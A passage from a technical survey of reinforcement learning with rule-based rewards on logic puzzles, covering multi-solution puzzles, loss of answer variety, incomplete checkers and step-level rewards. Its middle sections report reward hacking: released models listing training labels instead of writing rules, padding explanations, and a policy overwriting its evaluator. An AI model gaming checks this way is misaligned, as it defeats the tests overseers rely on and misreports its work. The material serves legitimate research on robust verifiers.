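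The table gives the average accuracy over three runs. An answer counted as correct if it was any valid solution.

| Training method | N-Queens, several solutions | Futoshiki, several solutions | Sudoku, several solutions | Sudoku, one solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, all listed solutions | 55.34% | 14.99% | 9.13% | 87.85% |
| One random solution, fixed | 61.13% | 14.22% | 13.65% | 87.53% |
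| Unique puzzles only | 66.85% | 19.13% | 66.39% | 89.19% |
| CC-Loss | 75.76% | 69.30% | 76.58% | 88.26% |
| MinLoss | 77.22% | 70.35% | 76.93% | 88.25% |
| I-ExplR | 79.46% | 70.88% | 80.19% | 88.73% |
| SelectR | 79.68% | 71.57% | 81.73% | 88.69% |

On Sudoku, leaving every multi-solution puzzle out of training worked much better than training naively on them, and choosing one target solution at a time worked better still. SelectR beat MinLoss on all three puzzle types, but its lead over I-ExplR was small compared with the variation between runs.

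The network trained only on puzzles with one solution scored 66.39%, while the published network, also trained only on such puzzles, scored less than 25%. Nandwani and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stopped. They chose the stopping point using validation puzzles that included some with several solutions, while the published network had overfitted to puzzles with one solution.

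All the methods compared did worse on Sudokus with more solutions. Those Sudokus also had fewer printed digits, which could explain part of the decline. Extra solutions usually make a puzzle easier for a symbolic solver.

### Newer methods for grid networks

With complete lists of solutions, Daimi's network solved 98.3% of multi-solution Sudokus using MinLoss, and about the same share using the target nearest to its draft. On Nandwani and colleagues' Sudokus, which had at most five solutions listed, Daimi's method solved 89.3%. It also found a wider variety of solutions, reaching an average of 53.6% of a puzzle's solutions from 20 random starting grids, compared with 14.7% for MinLoss.

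Daimi also tested a method that trains on rule violations and needs no stored solutions. It solved only 0.1% of the multi-solution Sudokus with the usual eight revisions, but 92.5% with 1,000. The rules alone can therefore be enough to train a grid network, but the network then needs much more computation for each answer.

*Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss that is unaffected by how many solutions a puzzle has. The network learns the rules from finished grids by predicting each cell from the others. For the two knights, B's role determines A's in both solutions, so the network can learn from either one that the roles match. In a finished Sudoku, the other 80 cells likewise determine each digit, even if the original puzzle had many solutions.

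Without a further change, this method learned too few rules to solve any Sudokus. Once the network has learned the row rule, it can predict any missing digit from its row, so learning the column and box rules would not improve its predictions. Defresne and colleagues therefore made the loss ignore ten random cells at each prediction. After training on 100 of Nandwani and colleagues' multi-solution Sudokus, their system solved all 256 test puzzles. An exact solver did the final search, so the result shows that the network had learned the rules, but not that it could solve the puzzles itself.

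### What changes when a model writes its answer in order

A language model can represent both solutions to the knights puzzle without mixing them, because it chooses B's role after writing A's:

$$P(A, B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

It can make A a knight half the time and still give B the same role nearly every time. Nandwani and colleagues noted this possibility but did not test it.

Filling in a Sudoku's cells in order doesn't guarantee a valid answer. The first empty cell may have several possible digits, and once the model has written one, it must complete the grid around that choice. Reasoning lets it work out a whole solution before it starts the answer.

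### Puzzles that were supposed to be unique

Authors often state that their puzzles have one solution, but checks sometimes find more. For *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 logic-grid puzzles to test a method in which a program checks each of a language model's deductions. When they checked the puzzles for uniqueness, they found that two, E3-Sport and M2-Nationals, each had two valid solutions. Because they scored answers by exact match, a model could have given a valid solution to either puzzle and received no credit.

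The paper's description of the check is unclear. It describes running a constraint propagator, which crosses out impossible values, on the stored solution and confirming that no alternatives remain. If the stored solution were already filled in, no alternatives could remain, even if the puzzle had other solutions. Starting from the clues alone would work, because a single value left in every cell would prove that the solution is unique.

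Those puzzles were for testing, but the problem also occurs in reinforcement learning. The clearest known case there is *Enigmata*, where a later team repaired two verifiers that had accepted only one of several valid solutions. Maze-Hard, which researchers use to train grid networks, has a similar problem. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) points out that a Maze-Hard maze can have several shortest paths but the dataset stores only one, so an answer that differs from the stored path may still be valid.

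None of the audits discussed here shows how common puzzles with more than one valid answer are in large training sets. Three experts rated 1,200 puzzles from *VisualSphinx* (2025), a set of picture puzzles for reinforcement learning, and judged about 78% to be at least as good as the human-written originals, but they did not separately count puzzles with more than one valid answer.

Developers who have both a rule check and stored solutions can look for puzzles with several solutions during training with almost no extra work. If an answer passes a complete rule check but differs from the stored solution, the puzzle has at least two solutions. The absence of such answers doesn't prove that a puzzle has only one solution, because the policy may never produce a second one.

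### What a rule check cannot settle

A rule check accepts any valid solution, not only the one the puzzle's creator intended. If a newspaper accidentally omits one of a Sudoku's starting digits, a reader may find a valid grid that differs from the printed answer. A rule check would accept the reader's grid, which is fair to the reader but doesn't reveal the misprint. The problem is worse when a model must infer a hidden rule from a few examples, because many rules may fit them.

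Questions about a single cell cause a different problem. In the knights puzzle, "Is A a knight?" has no single answer, since A is a knight in one solution and a knave in the other. But if a third person, C, says that A and B have the same role, C must be a knight, because that statement is true in both solutions. "Is C a knight?" therefore has one correct answer even though the puzzle has two solutions.

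The verifier needs a solver to score a one-cell answer properly. If it accepts any value that appears in at least one solution, "yes" and "no" would both earn the reward for A. It is better to ask only about cells that have the same value in every solution, or to let the model answer that the clues don't determine the value. Asking for the complete grid avoids the problem and lets an ordinary rule check score the answer.

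### Training can settle on one solution

A rule check gives every valid solution the same reward, but training can still make one of them dominate. Consider a simple policy with a separate adjustable score $z_c$ for each possible answer $c$, where a higher score makes the answer more likely. If $\pi_c$ is the answer's probability, $r_c$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward, the gradient is

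$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_c} = \pi_c\,(r_c - \bar r)$$

Suppose one valid answer has a probability of 40%, another has 10%, and the rest are wrong. The average reward is 0.5, so the gradients for the two valid answers are 0.20 and 0.05. The more common answer's gradient is four times as large, so training widens the gap between the two probabilities.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, proved that under idealised conditions this feedback leads one solution to take over. To measure the effect, they built a benchmark of problems with several solutions, including graph colouring and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Let $q_c$ be the share of the model's correct answers that give solution $c$. The probability that two correct answers differ is

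$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

If a model spread its answers evenly over six colourings, the probability that two independently sampled answers differ would be about 0.83. If 95% of its answers gave one colouring and each of the other five got 1%, the probability would be about 0.10.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with three reinforcement-learning methods on five kinds of problem, and the variety of its answers fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, gave valid answers in all 1,024 attempts at 128 graph-colouring problems, but eight attempts at the same graph produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. The researchers had no earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison, so they couldn't attribute its lack of variety to this kind of training.

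Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, listed every solution to a set of Countdown problems and counted how many a model found in 320 attempts. In one training run, first-try accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5% while the share of solutions found fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. In another, accuracy rose from 12.1% to 42.9% and the share fell from 46.7% to 26.8%. Part of the decline came from problems the later models no longer solved at all, but the share found also halved on problems the models solved throughout training.

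The model could still sometimes reach the lost solutions. When Zhou and Li supplied the opening number and operation for solution routes that the first model rarely used, the share of attempts that completed the chosen route rose from 1.8% to 21.2%.

This loss of variety does little harm to someone who only wants a Sudoku solved. It matters more when people want a choice or when conditions change. D'Aliberti and colleagues tested changing conditions by removing an option, such as a colour or an ingredient, after a model had given eight answers. Models trained to keep several solutions were more likely to have given one that still worked.

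### Choosing a remedy

When the model must give a complete answer and a program can test all the rules, accepting any valid solution is the best default, because it avoids marking valid solutions wrong. Supervised training of a grid network has no such program, so it needs a method such as MinLoss.

Filtering out puzzles with more than one solution makes it safe to grade an answer by comparing it with the reference solution, and ensures that every question about a single cell has one correct answer. The filter can stop as soon as it finds a second solution, as the solver in *BeyondBench* (2025) does. Wong and colleagues used solvers in this way when they removed digits from their Sudokus. The search is quick on small puzzles but can be hard on large ones.

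Keeping only puzzles with exactly one solution also changes what the model practises on. This filter would reject about 70% of randomly generated eight-person knights-and-knaves puzzles, including some with no solution, and every Sudoku with fewer than 17 printed digits. Nandwani and colleagues' first test shows that a network trained only on puzzles with one solution can fail badly on puzzles with several, so the filter is a poor choice if the model will later face tasks with many valid answers.

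Adding clues until only one solution remains saves puzzles that a filter would discard. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), which tests whether language models give in to false claims, starts each logic puzzle with a random solution and adds true clues until no other solution fits. It then removes any clue that isn't needed, and a separate program checks the result by reading the English text. The extra clues can make a puzzle easier, and they must come from a known solution. In *AutoLogi* (2025), about 30% of the additional constraints written by a language model made the puzzle unsolvable.

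Training for variety makes sense only when several solutions are useful. D'Aliberti and colleagues save one verified example of each solution the model finds and keep training the model on all of them equally. On harder graph-colouring problems, this raised the effective number of different solutions from 1.04 to 1.55. It also improved average accuracy across their tasks. The method can preserve only solutions that the model has already found.

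Other methods change the training objective. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) penalizes the policy for spreading its probability unevenly over correct answers. This raised the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points, while first-try accuracy stayed competitive. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) replaces the usual KL penalty with one that grows when the policy stops giving answers the original model gave. The model trained with this penalty kept several styles of solution, compared with one under the usual penalty.

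As *MS-TTRL* (2026) points out, methods that reward a variety of outcomes generally assume a reliable way to tell which outcomes are valid. A complete rule check provides one for logic puzzles. If a learned reward model accepts some wrong grids, a bonus for variety could also reward the policy for finding new kinds of mistakes.

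## Rule checks that leave out part of the task

A rule check is exact only for the rules in its program. If the programmer forgets a rule, the check still accepts every valid answer, because valid answers obey the remaining rules. But it also accepts any answer that breaks only the forgotten rule, and training rewards that answer in full.

### One grid for every puzzle

A Sudoku checker that ignores the printed digits would accept any of about $6.7 \times 10^{21}$ correctly filled grids for every puzzle, so a policy could always earn full reward by memorising one grid. A checker that included the printed digits but did not check the boxes would do less damage. No single grid could pass for two puzzles that print different digits in the same cell, so the policy would have to work on each puzzle separately. It would learn to complete Latin squares, a skill related to solving Sudoku.

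The memorised grid is a hypothetical example, but a real model has made the kind of mistake that such a checker would miss. *From Zero to Sudoku Hero* (2025), by the chip company Cerebras, describes giving an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model 4×4 Sudokus in several layouts. The model scored lower in one layout, mainly because it gave solutions to a different puzzle from the one in the prompt. Cerebras noticed this because it tested separately whether a grid was valid and whether it solved the given puzzle. Without the second test, a reward function would have rewarded these answers from the first training step. The Sudoku checker in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) guards against the same mistake by testing whether a solving step changed any existing digit.

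Before training, developers can test whether a checker compares answers with the puzzle's printed digits by submitting one puzzle's solution as the answer to another. A complete checker rejects that solution whenever the two puzzles have different printed digits in the same cell.

### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) document a clear case of a policy exploiting an incomplete logic check. They gave language models descriptions of several trains, including features such as the colour and length of each car, and told them which trains were going east and which west. The models had to write a rule in Prolog, a logic programming language, that picks out the eastbound trains from their features.

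The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a set of about 19,000 tasks at 20 difficulty levels that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. Its generator chooses a hidden rule, creates trains at random and uses the rule to label them. A reference match would work badly here, because people can write the same rule in many ways and several different rules may fit the examples. The original check therefore runs the model's answer $H$ together with the facts $B$ about the trains, and accepts it if

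$$B \cup H \models E^{+} \quad\text{and}\quad B \cup H \not\models E^{-}$$

The symbol $\models$ means "logically implies". The answer must imply that every train in $E^+$ is eastbound and must not imply this for any train in $E^-$, which contains the westbound trains.

This check tests only whether an answer gives each train the right label, eastbound or westbound. In the paper's example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. But a model can also pass the check by answering "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound", which only repeats the labels given in the question.

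To tell the two apart, Helff and colleagues rename the objects and check the same answer again. Train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and the cars get new names too, while colours and other features stay the same. The model doesn't see the renamed puzzle or write a new answer.

| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it has a red car | passes | passes |
| train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound | passes | fails |
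| A train is eastbound if it has the car named car0 | passes | fails |

An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut. The last row follows the pattern of GPT-5's answer to one task, a "rule" that was a long list of individual cars joined by "or". On another task, GPT-5 Mini listed ten eastbound trains. A format check would catch GPT-5 Mini's list, because the prompt asks for a rule with a condition, but it wouldn't catch GPT-5's list, which is written in the form of a rule.

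The renaming test can also miss answers that only list the examples. A model could describe each eastbound train by all its colours and lengths, then join the descriptions with "or". This answer contains no names, so it could pass both checks and still fail on new trains. Testing answers on unseen trains would catch it, but would also reject some genuine rules that fit every example the model was shown.

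### Shortcuts in released models

Helff and colleagues tested each model once on 1,000 tasks, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. "Solved" in the table means the answer passed the renaming test.

| Model | Trained with RLVR | Solved, hardest 250 | Shortcuts, hardest 250 | Shortcuts, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumably | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | presumably | 44% | 59 | 83 |
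| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | presumably | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | presumably | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | presumably | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | yes | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | yes | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | yes | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (chat) | presumably not | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Four GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 models | presumably not | 0–2% | 0 | 0 |
| Three Ministral 3 models | no | 2–7% | 0 | 0 |

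The shortcuts would have badly distorted a ranking based on labels alone. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5 Nano would have scored about 77% and GPT-5 50%, although GPT-5 Nano found a real rule only 3% of the time.

About 460 of the roughly 500 shortcuts came from the harder half of the difficulty levels. Helff and colleagues conclude that models resort to listing labels when finding a rule becomes too hard. However, GPT-5 Nano alone produced almost three quarters of the shortcuts, so the totals mostly reflect the behavior of one small model. GPT-5 Mini also took more shortcuts when allowed more reasoning.

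The contrast between models with and without RLVR is less clear than the paper suggests. No model without RLVR took a shortcut, even though many failed nearly all the hard tasks and listing labels takes no skill. But two of the three Olmo models, which did have RLVR, took none either. Olmo 3.1 had the same kind of training as Olmo 3 32B for longer, and it took 13 shortcuts while Olmo 3 32B took none. This suggests that RLVR is a cause but doesn't prove it. The training methods of OpenAI's models are only presumed.

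Later results from the same research group further weaken the general pattern. AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* lists 56 combinations of model and effort setting, and 30 of them have no shortcuts. These 30 include newer reasoning models such as GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Nine combinations have more than ten shortcuts, and eight of those use OpenAI models. More reasoning also doesn't always lead to more shortcuts. GPT-5 Nano took 70 at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high, while the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B took 4, 57 and 11 at the same settings.

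### Two runs that differed only in the checker

Released models differ in size, data, training and much else, so comparing them can't show what caused the shortcuts. To isolate the cause, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on SLR-Bench with the standard Olmo 3 recipe. They rewarded one copy using the original label check and the other using the check with new names. Each run took about 500 steps on 64 H100 chips, and the researchers recorded the scores from both checks throughout.

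In the first run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the label score kept rising while the score under new names levelled off. By step 500, the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

The experiment is good evidence that the label check caused the shortcuts in that model, because its two runs were designed to differ only in that check. But it compares only one pair of runs, on a small model. It also doesn't show how OpenAI's models learned their shortcuts. They might have learned them the same way, but nothing public shows that OpenAI trained them with a check of this kind. Both the experiment and the survey of released models use one benchmark, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour extends to other kinds of reasoning.

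The fix in this case was to rename the objects, which takes a program almost no time. AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)* explains that SLR-Bench now comes with both checks, and the one with new names is called simply the "validation program".

### Which omissions a policy exploits

Some omissions do no harm. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared several omissions by weakening an exact check one part at a time. In their task, a program allows or blocks an action, such as a request to use a tool, based on ten features such as the user's role. A language model has to explain a decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so it is possible to compute exactly which features mattered in each case.

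The exact reward is high when a model names the features that mattered and no others. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on either this reward or a weakened one, then used the exact reward to score every model on 96 new cases. The model scored 0.731 before this training.

| What the reward left out | Exact score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
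| The difference between closely related features | 0.844 and 0.806 (two runs) |
| All the reasons, so that only the decision counted | 0.714 |
| Any penalty for naming irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| The same penalty, in a reward for naming enough features to settle the decision | 0.667 |

Under the last two rewards, the model padded its answers. In one answer, it named eight features when three had decided the case. The reward in the last row rose to 0.940 while the exact score fell below its starting point. When the reward counted only the decision, nearly every answer was right from the beginning, so 137 of the 150 steps had no learning signal and the model had nothing to exploit.

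Blurring related features mattered little, probably because it gave the policy no easy way to raise its score, such as padding, listing labels or repeating a memorised grid. Repeat runs with other models and settings confirmed that the reward in the last row does harm, but how much varied a lot. The evidence for the general lesson comes from small models and one family of tasks.

### Checks that can reject but not certify

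Sometimes nobody can write a complete check, but a partial one can still identify some wrong answers with certainty. If a Sudoku answer has two 7s in the same row, it's wrong, even if the checker ignores every other rule. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) calls such checks one-sided and proposes learning only from the answers they reject.

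One of their tests uses ZebraLogic, a set of zebra puzzles. The check confirms that the answer is a table with the right headings, the right number of houses and permitted values, but it doesn't test the answer against the clues. With four houses and four attributes, there are $(4!)^4 = 331{,}776$ ways to use each value exactly once, and all of them would pass. A policy could pass every time by writing the values in the order the puzzle mentions them, much as it could with the memorised Sudoku grid.

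Before training, 73% of the answers that this check accepted from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model were wrong, as were 77.5% of those it accepted from an 8-billion-parameter model. Every rejected answer was wrong, because a correct answer must have the right form. Ordinary GRPO does not account for acceptances being less reliable than rejections. In a group with both, it gives every accepted answer a positive advantage, including the roughly three in four that break a clue.

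Xu and colleagues' method, NOPO, gives accepted answers no direct push at all. It lowers the probability of each rejected answer $y$ with a strength of

$$\frac{c}{G}\cdot 2\,\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $c$ of the $G$ answers in the group passed, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. At the start $\Delta = 0$ and the second factor is 1. As the answer becomes less likely, the push fades, so training doesn't keep attacking a mistake that the model has already abandoned. With their setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the push halves once the answer is about 59,000 times less likely than before, which is a modest change for a text of thousands of tokens.

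Failures show the policy what to avoid but not what to do instead, and the first factor deals with this weakness. If all 16 answers fail, $c = 0$ and the group has no effect. Each rejected answer gets a weight of 0.75 if 12 answers pass, but only 0.25 if four pass.

The argument for ignoring acceptances is weaker than it sounds, though. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the expected policy gradient, so scoring accepted answers 0 and rejected ones −1 pushes the policy in the same average direction as scoring them 1 and 0. Some of the probability taken from rejected answers goes to wrong answers that pass the check. Any advantage of ignoring acceptances probably comes from the way the push fades, how groups are weighted, and not singling out the accepted answers the policy happened to sample.

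The results on ZebraLogic are still better than GRPO's. The table shows the share of puzzles that each model solved at least once in 16 attempts, judged against the true solutions.

| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.25% | 56.25% |
| GRPO | 74.38% | 60.62% |
| Rejections, with a small weight on acceptances | 75.00% | 59.38% |
| Rejections only, without the $c/G$ factor | not reported | 61.88% |
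| NOPO | 79.37% | 66.25% |

These percentages are consistent with a set of 160 puzzles, on which NOPO's lead over GRPO would be eight or nine puzzles. Xu and colleagues trained and tested on the same puzzles. This is less of a problem than usual because the reward contained no information about the solutions, but it means the test doesn't show whether the gain extends to new zebra puzzles. They did test transfer in programming. After training with NOPO on one set of problems, the model solved 29.5% of problems in three other sets within 16 attempts, compared with 23.7% before training and 23.3% after training with GRPO.

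Some of the gain on ZebraLogic may come from better formatting. Based on the reported error rates, the smaller model got about 19% of its answers right before training. Discarding the rejected answers would raise that to 27%, even though the model would be using the clues no better.

Success within 16 attempts also overstates how useful the model is to someone who has only the partial check, because that check can't distinguish the correct answer from the others that pass. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, NOPO raised first-try accuracy only from 25.0% to 26.9%, while GRPO raised it to 37.2%. With 512 attempts, the model solved 67.0% of the problems after NOPO and 48.5% after GRPO, compared with 51.1% before training. NOPO therefore seems most useful when a better check is available later, such as a hidden set of tests that selects among many programs. For generated zebra puzzles,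 writing the clues into the check would be better.

### Can a policy game an exact check?

Several authors have described rule-based rewards as safe from exploitation. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy (2025) wrote that RLVR trains models against "objective (non-gameable) reward functions", and that this allows much longer training. Gupta and Joshi note that the paper on PRIME, another training method, calls exact matching "unhackable", and that Srivastava and Aggarwal argue in a survey that a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. Xie and colleagues were slightly more careful, calling their format rules for *Logic-RL* "nearly unhackable" after closing several loopholes.

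For some puzzles, a rule check can cover the whole task. Han and colleagues call their rewards for Sudoku and knights and knaves "exact and label-free". If the task is to produce a complete answer that obeys the rules, and the program tests all of them, then every accepted answer does the task, even if the policy guessed or reasoned badly to reach it. This also requires a parser that reads the answer correctly and a checker that the policy can't alter. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy could overwrite its evaluator, and 99.9% of its attempts ended up exploiting this.

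The claim fails when the program tests only part of what the designer wants. Helff and colleagues' check judged labels correctly, but the task was to find a rule. In *SAT-RL*, code that only imported a solver earned the reward for using one. Compilers and proof checkers have the same limit. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. An audit of five collections of formal problems reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that could not be proved. An automated attacker found patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs.

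The dispute is partly about what counts as gaming. Moya and colleagues use a strict definition, under which a reward is hackable only if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. A policy can increasingly exploit a check without meeting that condition. For example, if the share of answers accepted rises from 40% to 80% and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%, correct answers still increase from 36% to 48% of the total. In Helff and colleagues' experiment, the true score levelled off but didn't clearly fall. That may not be reward hacking under the strict definition, but the later rise in the label score still didn't indicate progress.

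*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, makes a milder and better-supported claim, that reward hacking is "easier against a learned proxy" than against a program. Huang and colleagues found this in mathematics, where the policy fooled their fine-tuned judge while training with rules alone stayed stable. Those rules checked for a correct final answer, which was what the researchers wanted. Rules would compare less favourably on the train puzzles, where a judge that read the answers might well detect that a model had only listed the labels.

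## Rewards that check the reasoning steps

A program that checks only the final answer gives a correct answer the same reward whether the network reached it by a sound deduction, an invalid argument or a random guess. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no puzzle, a third of the time if "unknown" is also an option, and once in $2^n$ tries on a knights-and-knaves puzzle with $n$ people.

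Suppose a policy properly works out 20% of its puzzles and guesses the rest, and a guess succeeds with probability $g$. The share of rewarded answers that are guesses is then $0.8g/(0.2+0.8g)$:

| Puzzle | Chance of a lucky guess | Guesses among rewarded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1/2 | 67% |
| True, false or unknown | 1/3 | 57% |
| Knights and knaves, 3 people | 1/8 | 33% |
| Knights and knaves, 5 people | 1/32 | 11% |
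| Knights and knaves, 8 people | 1/256 | 1.5% |

Training still favours working the puzzle out, because that always earns the reward, while a guess earns it only with probability $g$. But the difference in average reward is $1-g$, so on yes-or-no puzzles, where $g = 1/2$, the incentive to reason is half as strong as it would be if guesses never succeeded.

Invalid arguments can do more harm than random guesses because a policy can learn to repeat them. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, give the example of a model that concludes that Alex lacks access because Alex is not a manager. This is a fallacy, since Alex may have access for another reason, but an answer-only reward reinforces it whenever Alex does lack access. Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2025), in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, describe right answers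 with unsound reasoning in mathematics too. An answer-only reward also penalises any valid steps in a response whose answer is wrong, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriLogic*.

### What answer-only rewards do to the written reasoning

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rewarded only for correct answers come to depend on the reasoning they write. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 Reasoning Gym tasks, including small Sudokus and Futoshiki, one at a time.

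To measure causal importance, they cut the model's reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, forced it to answer, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of the answer it had originally given. The score is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. A score near 0 means that the model had effectively settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. To measure sufficiency, they deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o mini reaches the same answer both times.

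Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On the tasks where both ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about 5 points better on average than one trained with reasoning. On the other tasks, the model trained with reasoning did about 18 points better. A Llama model trained on Futoshiki ended up writing only the placeholder "reasoning process here", much as early versions of the *Logic-RL* model had done.

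Causal importance and sufficiency don't always decline. On hard competition mathematics, both rose as the Qwen model's accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Yu and colleagues also found two remedies. The first was to have the model imitate 64 worked examples before the reinforcement learning. On eight of the worst tasks, again including small Sudokus and Futoshiki, its final causal importance was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and its sufficiency was about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. The second was to add either measure to the reward, which improved both and left accuracy about the same.

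However, neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. An argument with a false step can lead GPT-4o mini to the same wrong conclusion twice and count as sufficient. A validity check, on the other hand, could miss that a model settled on an answer first and then wrote a valid proof of it.

### Testing a step with a solver

A symbolic solver can test a step's validity once the step has been translated into a formula, usually by the model itself. The solver looks for a case in which the premises are true and the step is false. If none exists, the premises entail the step. It then looks for a case in which the premises and the step are all true. If none exists, the premises contradict the step. If both kinds of case exist, the premises don't determine whether the step is true.

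In the island puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

| Premises | Step | Could it be false? | Could it be true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both statements | Zoey is a knave | no | yes | entailed |
| Both statements | Oliver is a knave | yes | no | contradicted |
| Zoey's statement only | Oliver is a knight | yes | yes | open |

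Oliver is a knight, but that doesn't follow from Zoey's statement alone. The same step would pass a check that used both statements as premises. If a puzzle has only one solution, its clues entail every correct fact about that solution, so a check against all the clues accepts a correct guess about one house or cell just as it accepts a deduction.

Zhang and colleagues' method, PROOF-R1, deals with this by requiring the model to state the facts and the inference rule behind each step. The solver checks the conclusion against those facts only, and another program checks that the step applies the stated rule. Later steps can't build on a conclusion that failed. PROOF-R1 also traces the final answer back through the facts it depends on, and credits only the steps on that path for a correct answer.

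On ProverQA, a set of generated logic problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already answered nearly all the problems correctly, so its accuracy had little room to improve. After training with PROOF-R1, 94.4% of the model's reasoning steps passed the rule check, compared with 89.3% for the best of the other methods.

Chen and colleagues assign credit to larger parts of a response. Their model writes one argument that the statement is true, another that it is false, and a third that the premises don't settle it. The proof checker Lean tests the proofs in the first two. Each argument gets its own advantage, in addition to the one for the final answer. Average gains over the strongest competing methods ranged from 1.8 to 6.4 points across three models.

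### Paying for new deductions

A valid step can still be useless, for example if it repeats a clue. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward called SPRING to discourage such steps. The policy translates the clues into formulas, alternates between prose and formal steps, and gives its solution. The solver Z3 then checks the formal steps.

A step is valid if the clues and the puzzle's general rules together entail it. It is novel if it is valid, doesn't repeat a clue, and doesn't already follow from the general rules and the earlier accepted steps. It is contradictory if it can't be true together with the clues and those earlier steps. Z3 also tests whether all the steps are consistent with the final solution. The reward is

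$$R = r_{\text{base}} + (0.5 + 0.5\,r_{\text{acc}})(0.40\,r_{\text{novel}} + 0.30\,r_{\text{consistent}} - 0.15\,r_{\text{contra}})$$

$$r_{\text{base}} = 0.15\,r_{\text{parsed}} + 0.10\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.60\,r_{\text{acc}}$$

where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct solution. If every part runs from 0 to 1, a flawless response earns 1.55. A readable correct solution that gains nothing from its steps earns 0.85, and a wrong solution with the best possible step scores earns 0.60. Correctness therefore still counts for more than the steps do. SPRING gives the whole response a single score, so unlike PROOF-R1 it can't direct credit to particular steps.

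Before checking any steps, Z3 tests whether the translated clues have exactly one solution. If they don't, the response receives only $r_{\text{base}}$. This catches translations that contradict themselves or lose an essential clue, but not wrong translations that happen to have one solution. For instance, if the policy reversed "left" and "right" throughout, the clues might describe a mirror image of the street, and Z3 would accept valid deductions about the wrong puzzle. Only the accuracy part of the reward would detect the mistake.

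Ali and colleagues compared SPRING with an answer-only reward, which is given for a readable, correct answer. The table shows the share of puzzles solved. SPRING's figures are averages over three runs, while the answer-only figures are the better of the results from two prompts.

| Model | Zebra puzzles, answer only | Zebra, SPRING without novelty | Zebra, SPRING | Knights and knaves, answer only | Knights and knaves, SPRING |
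|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6% | 19.3% | 54.0% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3% | 61.4% | 73.7% | 76.6% | 88.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0% | 53.7% | 55.7% | 81.4% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9% | 69.4% | 77.9% | 77.1% | 93.1% |

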